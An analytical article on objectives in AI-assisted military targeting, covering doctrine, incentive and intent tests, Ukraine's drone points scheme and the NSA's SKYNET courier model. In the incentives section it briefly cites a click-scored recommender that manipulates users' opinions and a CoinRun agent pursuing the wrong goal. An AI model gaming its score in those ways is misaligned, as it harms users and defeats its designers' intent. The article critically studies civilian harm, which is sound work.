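# Objectives and indirect effects in AI-assisted military targeting

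## What targeting-support systems do and how they are given objectives

Military targeting means selecting people and things to act against, matching a weapon or other means to each, and checking the result. Staffs have used computers for parts of this work for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Developers train newer systems on large datasets, and staffs use them for questions that have no formula, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group.

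A targeting-support system is software that helps people find and choose military targets or time strikes, but does not itself fire. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the most important distinction is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the sequence from detection to strike.

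Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by function. Some describe, for instance by plotting last month's phone locations on a map. Some predict, for instance by estimating the chance that a phone's owner carries messages for a militia. Others prescribe a course of action, such as a weapon and an hour. Many systems do more than one of these, and militaries rarely use them singly. *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026) discusses AI targeting as a stack of surveillance infrastructure, data pipelines and battle-management software. Discussing the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at one of its co-publishers, says that developers chain several algorithms together and that the flaws of one feed into the next. So there is seldom a single objective to inspect, because each component has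 its own, as does the headquarters that uses them. For civilians, the important question is whether any of these objectives rewards harming or using the people around a target.

### The targeting cycle

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the best-documented version of the process in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A commander states objectives; staffs develop and rank targets, match weapons to them and assign forces; units carry out the strikes; analysts assess the results, and the cycle starts again. Targets that appear at short notice go through a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Fixing a target means confirming its identity and exact position. Staffs then track it during the "target" step, when they choose a means of attack and a commander decides whether to strike. Both versions involve finding and identifying targets, choosing among them, timing the strike,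 carrying it out and assessing the result. According to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries now concentrate decision-support AI in planning, targeting and evaluation, before force is used.

Drones and intercepts produce more material than analysts can watch or read, so software helps find targets by picking out what may be of interest. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *What is the kill chain*, describes a platform that processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time. People decide in advance what the sensors should look for, and then what to do with each detection. They can pursue it at once, pass it to slower planning, keep watching, or drop it, perhaps adding it to a no-strike list of protected sites.

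Identifying a target means establishing what or who it is, and exactly where it is. Software identifies a tank by comparing its image with labelled images. An image of a person in ordinary clothes may contain nothing to compare, so the person's identity has to be inferred from records. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that some systems predict a person's links to a terrorist organisation, or seniority within it, from contacts with others in the network. A board or similar body then has to confirm that the proposed target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. A further check by intelligence agencies is optional under US doctrine, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because that would overstretch the agencies.

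There are usually more valid targets than aircraft or shells to strike them, so US staffs look for "high-payoff" targets, whose loss would contribute significantly to the US plan. Software can rank the candidates, calculate which weapon would do the wanted damage given a target's size, shape and hardness, and estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure. Commanders approve the list and authorise the strike, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid them to base the decision on either a numeric process or a casualty estimate alone.

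The timing of a strike depends on how long the target stays in one place. Software can track a vehicle from one camera to the next, or compare a phone's position with its usual movements, and a commander decides whether to use the opportunity to strike. Planned US air strikes run on a 72-hour cycle (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The few aircraft on alert handle fleeting targets, and the staff may know less about these targets than about planned ones when the weapon is released.

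During a strike, the software does mostly clerical work. The Maven Smart System, the main US targeting platform, sends target data and fire orders to artillery units after a human has approved them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Middle East: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Ukraine's ministry states the same rule. After the strike, software helps analysts sort imagery and mission reports, while people judge whether to strike again and whether the strike advanced the wider aim.

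The human role may be smaller in practice than on paper. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. An officer who approves names from a ranked list also does not see the names that the software left off, and may not know why it ranked one above another. The objective used to produce the list has therefore already influenced much of the outcome before the officer makes the final decision.

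### Pattern of life and relational data

Two kinds of record do most of the work when the target is a person.

A pattern of life is a record of someone's routines, built from phone data, camera footage and other surveillance. Suppose an office worker's phone leaves a flat at 7.40 on weekdays, pauses outside a primary school and reaches the same building at 8.30. After a month, anyone with the records can predict where she will be at eight next Tuesday, and can tell if she departs from her routine. The same records show roughly when her child is at the school gate. Phones are an especially important source of this information. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, based on leaked US documents, describes a simulated cell tower, mounted on a drone, that forces a target's phone to connect and reveal its position.

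Relational data is data about links between people, such as calls, chat groups, shared addresses and family ties. From an ordinary phone bill, a stranger could probably guess that a number called every evening belongs to a spouse and one called only in working hours belongs to a manager, but would have more trouble identifying a plumber called once. If the caller's cousin had joined an armed group, the bill would show a link to that group but not what the cousins discussed.

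US doctrine calls for this kind of information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's list of target characteristics includes both a target's "necessary relationships", meaning the other people or organisations it needs in order to function, and the nature of those relationships. Call records are good evidence that a relationship exists but much weaker evidence of its nature, which is usually what distinguishes a fighter's subordinate from a relative.

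### Where an objective enters

An objective is whatever a system, or the organisation using it, is set to increase, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. In an imaginary system that scores every adult in a city on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, the objective could enter at five places.

One source of a system's objective is the labelled examples developers use to train the model. Ukraine's ministry offers companies 5 million annotated frames from military missions, and someone had to decide what counted as a tank or an infantry group in each frame. When the system assesses people, the label "member" records an intelligence officer's earlier judgement. If that officer counted police clerks or paymasters as members, training will push the model to score similar people highly, and the model will look accurate when tested against the same labels.

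Developers also choose what the model predicts, such as the probability that a person belongs to an armed group, their rank, where a phone will be at midnight, or the number of people in a building. Each is a measurable proxy for what the commander wants. A high probability of membership does not establish that the person is a lawful target or that killing them would bring any military benefit.

A score leads to action only once someone sets a threshold. Suppose 2,000 people in the city score above 0.9 and 10,000 score above 0.7. A headquarters that wants more targets can lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 and get five times as many, without any new evidence about anyone.

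Limits on harm can take the form of a ceiling or a penalty. Suppose plan A has an expected military value of 100 and 9 expected civilian deaths, while plan B has a value of 99 and no expected deaths. A planner who picks the plan with the highest value among those with no more than 10 expected deaths selects A. A planner who subtracts one point of value for each expected death scores A at 91 and B at 99, and selects B. The ceiling is a constraint, so a plan gets no credit for staying further below it. Real procedures mix the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staffs to minimise civilian damage when they match weapons to targets, and also send strikes whose expected damage exceeds a regional command's criteria up to the defence secretary or the president.

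Finally, there are the measures superiors use to judge a unit. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine calls the time from detection to engagement the primary measure of battlefield effectiveness. This makes military sense, since a target may move before it is struck. But the time can be just as short for a strike on the wrong car as for a strike on the right one. Supporters of Maven often cite how few staff it needs, which also doesn't show whether strikes hit the right targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognise the general problem that a mission can hit the designated target at the designated time and still not achieve its objective. This seems to be the easiest of the five places to overlook, because it lies outside the software. Even if the model is cautious, a unit under pressure to produce targets can make the system permissive just by lowering the threshold.

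### Four ways third parties enter targeting

A targeting-support system can treat association with known fighters as evidence that someone is a target. A man who often calls them gets a higher score than one who does not. If he is only their cousin or their grocer, the system has made a mistake that may get him killed. His death does not help the commander defeat the group, but it would still be included in a tally of targets struck.

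Associates or a home can also reveal the location of a target who is careful with his own phone. His driver may be less careful. His wife's phone may show which house the family has moved to, and his routine may show that he sleeps there. This is one form of indirect-effect strategy, which reaches or weakens a target by acting on or through other people or things.

An attacker may instead harm an associate because that weakens a network. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend social network analysis for this purpose because action against one node changes how the network works, which in turn changes conditions around it. In one of their examples, capturing a terrorist cell's courier degrades the enemy's ability to pass orders. Many such associates are fighters and lawful targets in their own right. The same calculation becomes dangerous when the network includes a banker, a doctor and two brothers,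 because a measure of how much the network depends on a person does not indicate whether that person is a civilian.

Lastly, an attacker can harm civilians so that they or their leaders change their behaviour. Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, a target can be any person or group on whom lethal or non-lethal means can have psychological effects, including changes in attitude. The United States has entered a reservation and defines a target more narrowly, by the function it performs for the enemy. Yet the US Joint Chiefs of Staff list "the active or passive support of the population" among the possible components of an insurgency. None of this permits attacks on civilians. The means include broadcasts and aid, the choice of every target must comply with the law of war, and US doctrine treats injury to bystanders as counterproductive. But a plan can aim to change a population's attitude,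 and it then needs a firm rule about which means are prohibited.

The attacker needs to harm third parties only when using associates to weaken a network or civilians to apply pressure. If a target's family leaves the house an hour before the strike and he stays behind, the attacker loses nothing, because it used the family's records and had no use for their deaths. But if a courier escapes and goes on carrying messages, the network is as strong as before, and if a bombing meant to frighten a town hurts and frightens nobody, it has failed.

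Whether harm is a by-product or the means affects what a safeguard can achieve. When harm is a by-product, using a smaller weapon or striking at a different hour may spare people with little effect on the objective, though waiting sometimes means losing the target. If harm is the means, sparing anyone works against the objective, and a more capable system will find more effective ways to cause harm. A formal test of incentives makes this distinction precise. By-product harm can still be large. A planner who strikes a man at home because he is easiest to find there may kill his whole family, even though their deaths do nothing for the objective.

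The law also distinguishes deliberate attacks on civilians, which are unlawful whatever they might gain, from incidental harm to civilians, which can be lawful but must be minimised and weighed against military advantage. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only fighters, military objects and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Humans, not machines, remain responsible for these judgements, as the ICRC emphasises.

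### What is public

Very little is known about how any of these systems work internally. Human Rights Watch cites barriers including classification, trade secrets and poor documentation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven closely, say that classification limits their analysis of current systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues say they could not independently verify the accounts they reviewed.

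Even the military that carried out a strike may not know whether AI was used in the targeting. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, concerns a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. A US spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes that an official had linked to AI. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

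Writers on particular systems rely on a mix of sources. Doctrine and ministry publications are authoritative about how a process should run, but much less so about how it runs under pressure. Leaked documents show what officials wrote for one another, but they are usually fragments, and The Intercept acknowledged that its own set was not comprehensive. Anonymous soldiers and intelligence officers can describe what they did and what their superiors told them, but outsiders can seldom check these accounts, and most of these soldiers and officers probably never saw the code. Military spokespeople reply to only some allegations, and a denial may cover only one word of the claim. Hardly any of this material includes a training label, threshold or formula, so most claims about what a system was built to increase are inferences from how people used it.

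## How to tell whether an objective rewards harm to third parties

An objective can reward harm to bystanders, penalize it, or ignore it. Comparing two plans that differ only in how many bystanders die shows which. The objective rewards harm if the plan with more deaths scores higher, and penalizes it if that plan scores lower. If the two plans tie, the objective gives a planner no reason to choose the one that kills fewer bystanders.

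Real plans rarely differ only in who dies, because deaths have other consequences. For example, a headquarters might judge itself only by how long an armed group takes to pass on orders. A courier's death would raise that score, even though the measure doesn't mention couriers. To classify an objective, one has to trace a decision's effects through to what the objective measures.

### Causal paths and the control incentive

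*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with diagrams. One point stands for the decision, another for the score, and the rest for facts about the world. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into the decision shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing.

Their main example is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. The system can therefore raise its score by changing the user's opinions, for example with posts that stir strong emotions and make the user's clicks easier to predict, although its designers never wanted that.

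Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. In their definition, D is the decision, X is some fact about the world, and U is the score. U(X_d) is the score that would result if X took the value it would have had under a different decision d, while everything else stayed as the best policy leaves it. There is a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from the expected value of U. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from D through X to U. When the chain is present, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers.

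Suppose a strike on a man at home is scored only on whether he dies. In a causal diagram of the decision, a path runs from the strike through his death to the score. The strike also has an arrow to his family's deaths, but no path leads from those deaths to the score, so the objective creates no control incentive on their survival. His wife's phone has an arrow into the decision because it shows the planner where he is, so the objective rewards using her data but not harming her.

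That can change if the attacker has more options. If troops could close a road so that the family stayed in the house, and the target stayed with them, the decision to close it would affect the score through the family's whereabouts. The objective would then reward keeping them in the house, even though their deaths would still add nothing to the score. In the courier's case, the decision affects the score through the harm itself, as it does when an attacker bombs a town to frighten its leaders into concessions.

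A chain shows that harm affects the score, but not whether harm raises or lowers it. If the headquarters subtracts a point for every bystander killed, the diagram gains an arrow from the family's deaths to the score. This creates a control incentive on the family's survival, in this case to keep them alive.

The same analysis can help repair an objective. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. The system then can't raise its score by changing those opinions. Path-specific objectives, covered later, extend this idea.

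Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It does not measure how strong an incentive is, it works poorly when causal relations change over time, and it requires someone to know those relations. The last limit is a serious problem in war, where intelligence officers may disagree about whether a group will replace a courier who has been killed. But a plan depends on what the planner believes about cause and effect, so a planner who wrongly believes that bombing a town will turn it against its leaders still has a reason to bomb it.

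### Means and side effects

The doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas, draws a similar distinction. Under the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The usual illustration is a pair of bombers. In the version in McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), both bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and knows that the explosion will also destroy the hospital. The terror bomber hits the facility because the explosion will destroy the hospital, and he hopes the children's deaths will frighten the enemy into surrender.

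Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn the distinction into a test. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it. The terror bomber would have no reason to fly if the children were going to die anyway and their deaths would frighten the enemy, while the tactical bomber would still go. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a chain from the decision to the score, which is also the condition for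 a control incentive.

They also give a version of the test that needs only the agent's behaviour. An evaluator fixes an outcome in advance and sees whether the agent's choice changes. They apply this version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. Researchers had trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the right-hand end, so it had not been going there to collect the coin.

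This version could be useful for systems whose formulas are secret. If a system recommends bombing a commander's house at an hour when his brother is there, an inspector could rerun the case with the brother already dead. If the recommended hour stays the same, the brother's death was probably not a reason for choosing it. A change would be harder to interpret, because the commander's routine might also change after a death in the family. Ward and colleagues met a similar problem with the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had meant to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the text's subject.

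A harm that this test classes as unintended can still be inexcusable. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes that criminal law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects a person knows are virtually certain. Someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance money does not need the passengers to die, but the law can still treat their deaths as murder. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to do criminal harm in this way than by aiming at it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that under a narrow definition of intent, unacceptable outcomes can be dismissed as unintended side effects.

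The doctrine of double effect also requires the good to be in proportion to the harm. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that attackers must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm they foresee. An indifferent objective cannot meet Walzer's condition, because a system pursuing it would never give up any success to spare a bystander's life.

Many philosophers reject the doctrine, and McMahan thinks its supporters are now probably a minority among moral philosophers. Judith Jarvis Thomson objects that it would be absurd to tell a pilot to examine his intentions before deciding whether he may drop his bombs. On her view, the facility, the hospital and the deaths are what count for or against the bombing, and they are the same for both pilots. McMahan replies that people do not normally decide what is permissible by inspecting their intentions, which they often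 form only after deciding. The terror bomber, however, already has his reason and wants to know whether he may act on it. McMahan concludes that he may not act on it, since Thomson would agree that frightening the enemy cannot justify killing the children.

The distinction matters in practice to anyone choosing an objective, whoever is right about the ethics. The two bombers act alike only while the hospital is next to the facility. If the hospital moved across town, the tactical bomber would still attack the facility, but the terror bomber would attack the children at the new site.

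One difficulty does carry over to the diagrams. A planner could say that he needed the courier only to stop carrying messages, and that the death was a side effect. If the diagram has separate points for "messages stop" and "courier dies", the death is no longer part of the chain. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the general worry that what looks like an intended harm may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely tied to a foreseen bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn's answer is to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in order to gain from that involvement, whether or not the harm itself is useful. By that standard the plan uses the courier, however the planner labels the points. That alone does not make the strike wrong, since a courier may be a fighter and a lawful target.

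### Two options and a price on deaths

Suppose a military staff has two ways to strike the same man. Option A has a 0.9 probability of success and 4 expected civilian deaths, while option B has a 0.6 probability of success and 0.3 expected civilian deaths. A planner who scores only success picks A. Adding a ceiling of 5 expected deaths doesn't change that choice, because both options fall below it. The reported casualty ceilings in Gaza, covered later, are limits of this kind.

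If we subtract a penalty c for each expected death, A scores 0.9 − 4c and B scores 0.6 − 0.3c. B scores higher when 3.7c exceeds 0.3, which means c is above about 0.081. Choosing A over B adds 0.3 expected successes and 3.7 expected deaths, or about 12 deaths for each additional success. A planner who picks A accepts that rate, even if nobody has written it down.

An objective that is indifferent to harm to third parties and one that rewards it both lead to choosing A over B, so that choice cannot distinguish them. Adding option C makes it possible to tell them apart, because C is worse than A in both respects, with a 0.85 probability of success and 10 expected deaths.

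| Objective | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 | A |
| Success, with a ceiling of 5 expected deaths | 0.90 | 0.60 | over the ceiling | A |
| Success minus 0.05 per expected death | 0.70 | 0.585 | 0.35 | A |
| Success minus 0.10 per expected death | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.15 | B |
| Success plus 0.01 per expected death | 0.94 | 0.603 | 0.95 | C |

Only an objective that rewards deaths selects C. An objective with a small penalty for harm, such as 0.05, still selects A, so penalizing harm does not guarantee that anyone is spared.

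The example leaves out the option of not striking, which scores zero and beats both A and B once c exceeds 2. It also leaves out second attempts. If the staff can try B again after a failure, and the two attempts are independent, the chance of success rises to 0.84 with only 0.42 expected deaths. A c of about 0.017 is then enough to favor B over A. The example treats four near-certain deaths the same as a one-in-ten chance of forty, since both are four expected deaths. The figures are estimates, and under a ceiling on expected deaths a staff can make a plan acceptable by assuming that fewer people are at home. The example also gives no weight to injuries or destroyed homes, and it gives success the same value whether the man is a commander or a cook.

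The proportionality rule in the law of war also sets no acceptable number of deaths per success. The duty to take precautions applies too, so a strike with an acceptable score could still be unlawful if a less harmful way of carrying it out was available.

### Ukraine's points for drone units

Militaries seldom publish what they reward, but Ukraine has published much of one scheme. The Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, gives units points for hits on Russian soldiers and equipment. Units exchange the points for drones and other gear in an online government shop. The scheme is a measure superiors use to judge and supply units, not a targeting-support system.

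Troops claim points by uploading video to DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield-management software, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology body, check it (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

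The early values come from Kabachynskyi's article for United24 Media and date from around the scheme's launch in late 2024. In September 2025 the government doubled the points for striking Russian personnel. The later values below come from NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*, DT Next's *Gamifying the war* and the site Aeronaut. A dash marks a value missing from the early list.

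| Result | Early points | Later points |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 6 | 12 |
| Soldier wounded | – | 8 |
| Drone operator killed or disabled | – | 25 |
| Soldier captured with a drone | – | 120 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | up to 70 |

After the doubling, a destroyed tank was worth between three and four dead soldiers instead of between six and seven, which changed what a drone was best used for. By May 2026 the government had classified the values, but it still announces some changes. In March 2026 it added points for snipers and for new ways of using unmanned systems. In April it said that a drone operator was worth two infantrymen, although *Ukraine's 'Army of Drones' Bonus Drives 31% Monthly Increase In Kills* (JL, 2026), a repost of a Telegraph report, had already listed 25 points for an operator in January. On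 4 December the government set the reward for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone at five times the reward for the ordinary propeller type (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

Judging by these values, the table neither rewards nor penalizes harm to civilians, whose protection depends on the law, commanders' orders and the people who check the videos. If those checkers mistook a dead civilian for a soldier, the unit would earn 12 points.

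The table does reward keeping soldiers alive. Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange, so a capture earns ten times as many points as a kill. If we ignore risk and effort, a unit certain of killing a soldier would expect more points from attempting a capture if its chance of success were above one in ten. But a kill also earns four points more than a wounding. If a second strike on a wounded man earns those four points, the table rewards killing him, although the law forbids attacking soldiers whose wounds have put them out of the fight. The published accounts do not establish whether a second strike earns the extra points, or whether any unit has acted on the difference.

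There is some direct evidence that the scheme affects what units do. Soldiers told DT Next that infantry units without full drone teams had created them to earn equipment. Three of the most successful drone units said the points drove success and recruitment, according to the Telegraph report. One drone pilot described a line of drones waiting to strike any vehicle that appeared, though vehicles had become so rare that this might have happened without the points.

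The effect of changing the values is much harder to establish. Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister, told The Kyiv Independent that raising the reward for personnel had "paid off", and reported more than 35,300 Russians killed or seriously wounded in March 2026. In September 2025, competing drone teams killed or wounded 18,000, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025). But the number of competing units had only just risen from 95 to 400, and Russia was relying more on small infantry groups, which gave drone crews more soldiers and fewer vehicles to attack. Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told The Washington Post that the points changed because of this shift. Successful units also receive more drones, which helps them score again even if they choose targets as before.

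## SKYNET, the US programme that searched phone records for couriers

Al-Qaeda's leaders avoided phones and sent messages by courier, so finding a courier could lead to a leader. The CIA located Osama bin Laden partly by tracking a courier through phone calls. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used SKYNET to try to find more couriers in bulk phone records from Pakistan.

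Most of what is publicly known about SKYNET comes from two sets of slides that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. The more detailed set, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012 and describes an experiment whose results the analysts called preliminary. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the programme.

### How the search worked

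The records were metadata, which showed which phones were in contact, when, and through which cell towers, but not what anyone said. Analysts turned each phone's records into 80 features describing its owner's pattern of life, social network and travel. One feature was the number of different towers a phone had used, which was higher for couriers than for typical Pakistanis. According to the companion slides, NSA analysts also looked for people who travelled between Peshawar and Lahore, often swapped SIM cards or handsets, or only received calls.

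The analysts had seven examples of known couriers to learn from, each a pairing of a phone number with a SIM card. Their first method averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close it was to that average, but it performed poorly. They then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of towers, and the trees' combined votes determine the phone's score. As examples of ordinary people, the analysts used 100,000 randomly chosen phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This is a version of learning from positive and unlabelled examples, which comes up again with Lavender.

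To get more examples of couriers, the SKYNET team searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. These labels recorded an analyst's suspicion. Because the numbers were selected partly for travel, which the model also measured, the new examples were probably easier to tell apart from ordinary phones than a random set of couriers would have been.

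The courier model did not trace calls outward from known couriers, so a person could score highly without ever having contacted one. The rest of the programme made more use of links between people. Analysts treated being one or two calls away from a suspect as a further warning sign and looked for "sidekicks" who travelled with a possible courier.

The model's objective was to rank phones by how closely they resembled a courier's. The score did not depend on what later happened to a phone's owner, so the objective neither rewarded nor penalized harm. The main danger for civilians was that the model would pick out the wrong people and someone would act on the result.

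### False alarms among 55 million phones

The analysts applied the model to about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each method, they reported the share of ordinary phones it would flag (the false alarm rate) at a threshold that missed half the couriers.

Even a low false alarm rate produces many errors when few phones belong to couriers. Suppose n of N phones belong to couriers and the false alarm rate is f. The method correctly flags n/2 phones and wrongly flags f(N − n), so the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers is (n/2) / (n/2 + f(N − n)). Nobody outside the agency knows n, so the last two columns below use 100 and 1,000 as examples.

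| Method | False alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Flagged phones that are couriers', if 100 exist | If 1,000 exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of couriers, outgoing features only | 43% | 23.65 million | 1 in 473,000 | 1 in 47,300 |
| Average of couriers, all features | 20% | 11 million | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
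| Random forest, extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 10 |

Press reports sometimes mixed up the last two rows. SiliconANGLE (2016), for instance, gave 99,000 as the result of the 0.008% rate, more than 22 times the correct figure. The totals also count phones, so a person who owns several can be counted more than once.

The lowest rate is also very uncertain, because 0.008% of a test sample of 100,000 is only eight phones. Chance could easily have made it four or fifteen, which would mean 2,200 or 8,250 false alarms across the country. If 1,000 couriers existed, a random sample of that size would contain about two of them, so a couple of the eight might not have been errors. The 0.18% rate depends heavily on a single phone, because with seven couriers, a threshold that misses half of them falls close to the middle courier's score.

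The NSA did not have to investigate everyone above the threshold, and the analysts concentrated on the top of the ranking. The ranking produced with the extra examples included 21 phones the agency was already monitoring in the top 500, and 6 in the top 100. Random draws of the same sizes would have included an average of 0.64 and 0.13 such phones. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

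The comparison is some evidence that the model worked, but it is weaker than it looks because people under surveillance are not necessarily couriers. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included alleged Taliban members, officers of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The comparison therefore measures how closely the model's results matched the NSA's earlier suspicions. It is also unclear whether the analysts removed the phones used in training before they counted. If they didn't, some of the 21 may be phones the model had been trained on.

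A shorter list includes fewer innocent people but misses more couriers. If catching half of the couriers produces about 4,400 false alarms, a list of 500 would probably catch well under half. The experiment couldn't measure the error rate for so short a list, because 500 phones in 55 million is equivalent to about one phone in the test sample.

### Ahmad Zaidan

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore "probably" belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, though he may not have ranked first overall. The analysts' slide listed him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. Peter Bergen, a journalist who, like Zaidan, had interviewed bin Laden, had known him for over a decade and called him a first-class reporter.

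Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times, and his work required him to meet militants and people close to them. A reporter doing this work visits the same cities as a courier and calls some of the same kinds of people. Phone metadata shows where someone travelled and whom they called, but not why. His reporting probably explains his score, but this is an inference because the NSA did not publish a breakdown of it.

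He was probably already a suspect before SKYNET scored him. The slide included his number on a US terrorism watch list, which suggests that the government already had a file on him. The analysts presented his high score as a success, but it may only show that two doubtful judgements agreed.

Whether the score was a mistake depends on its use. If it was meant to identify phones that behaved like a courier's, Zaidan's score may have been correct. Watching him might even have led to bin Laden, who warned in a letter of May 2010 that someone could track journalists to a meeting without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan". The NSA would then have been using an associate to locate a target, and killing Zaidan would have ended the lead. But if officials read the same score as evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda, it could have helped put him on a list of people to kill. "If you are Al Qaeda,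 it means they can eliminate you," Zaidan says in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015).

### Patrick Ball's criticism and the replies

In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica showed the slides to Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Ball objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that if the NSA had tested the model on the records used to train it, the agency's estimate of its accuracy was worthless. He was more measured with SC Magazine, calling random forests a good method but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the testing inadequate.

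The charge that the model was tested on its own training records does not hold for the seven couriers, because the analysts left each one out in turn, trained the model on the other six and checked whether it could find the seventh. The charge may hold for the ordinary phones, because the slides do not make clear whether the analysts used the same 100,000 for training and testing. A random forest tends to give low scores to phones labelled innocent in its training data, so reusing them would have made the false alarm rate look too low.

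In Ball's second-hand critique, the point about unrepresentative data seems stronger to me than the point about testing, because leaving out one of the seven couriers shows only whether he resembles the other six.

 Couriers whom the NSA had not yet found may have escaped notice because they behaved differently.

Other replies concerned how the agency used the results. Martin Robbins questioned in The Guardian whether the results had informed targeting decisions at all, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that human analysts probably made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". The companion slides partly support Treinen, since they include a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports.

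The death toll and the dates also cast doubt on the most alarming accounts. Popular Science put the total killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below the 99,000 people the model might flag, so the United States cannot have been killing all of them. ZME Science wrote that SKYNET had been supplying targets since as early as 2007, but the NSA was still describing preliminary results in 2012.

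Just Security wrote that such scores were probably one of several sources of intelligence. Even so, a high score could cause harm by changing how an analyst reads an informant's ambiguous report.

### From scores to strikes

No public evidence ties a SKYNET score to a particular strike. Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, arguing that his place in the SKYNET results had put him on its "kill list". A federal court in Washington dismissed his claim in June 2018, in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The judge found that he had shown no link between the SKYNET results and the kill list, and had not named anyone in the results whom the United States had struck. The decision was based on what Zaidan had alleged, so it does not rule out a link.

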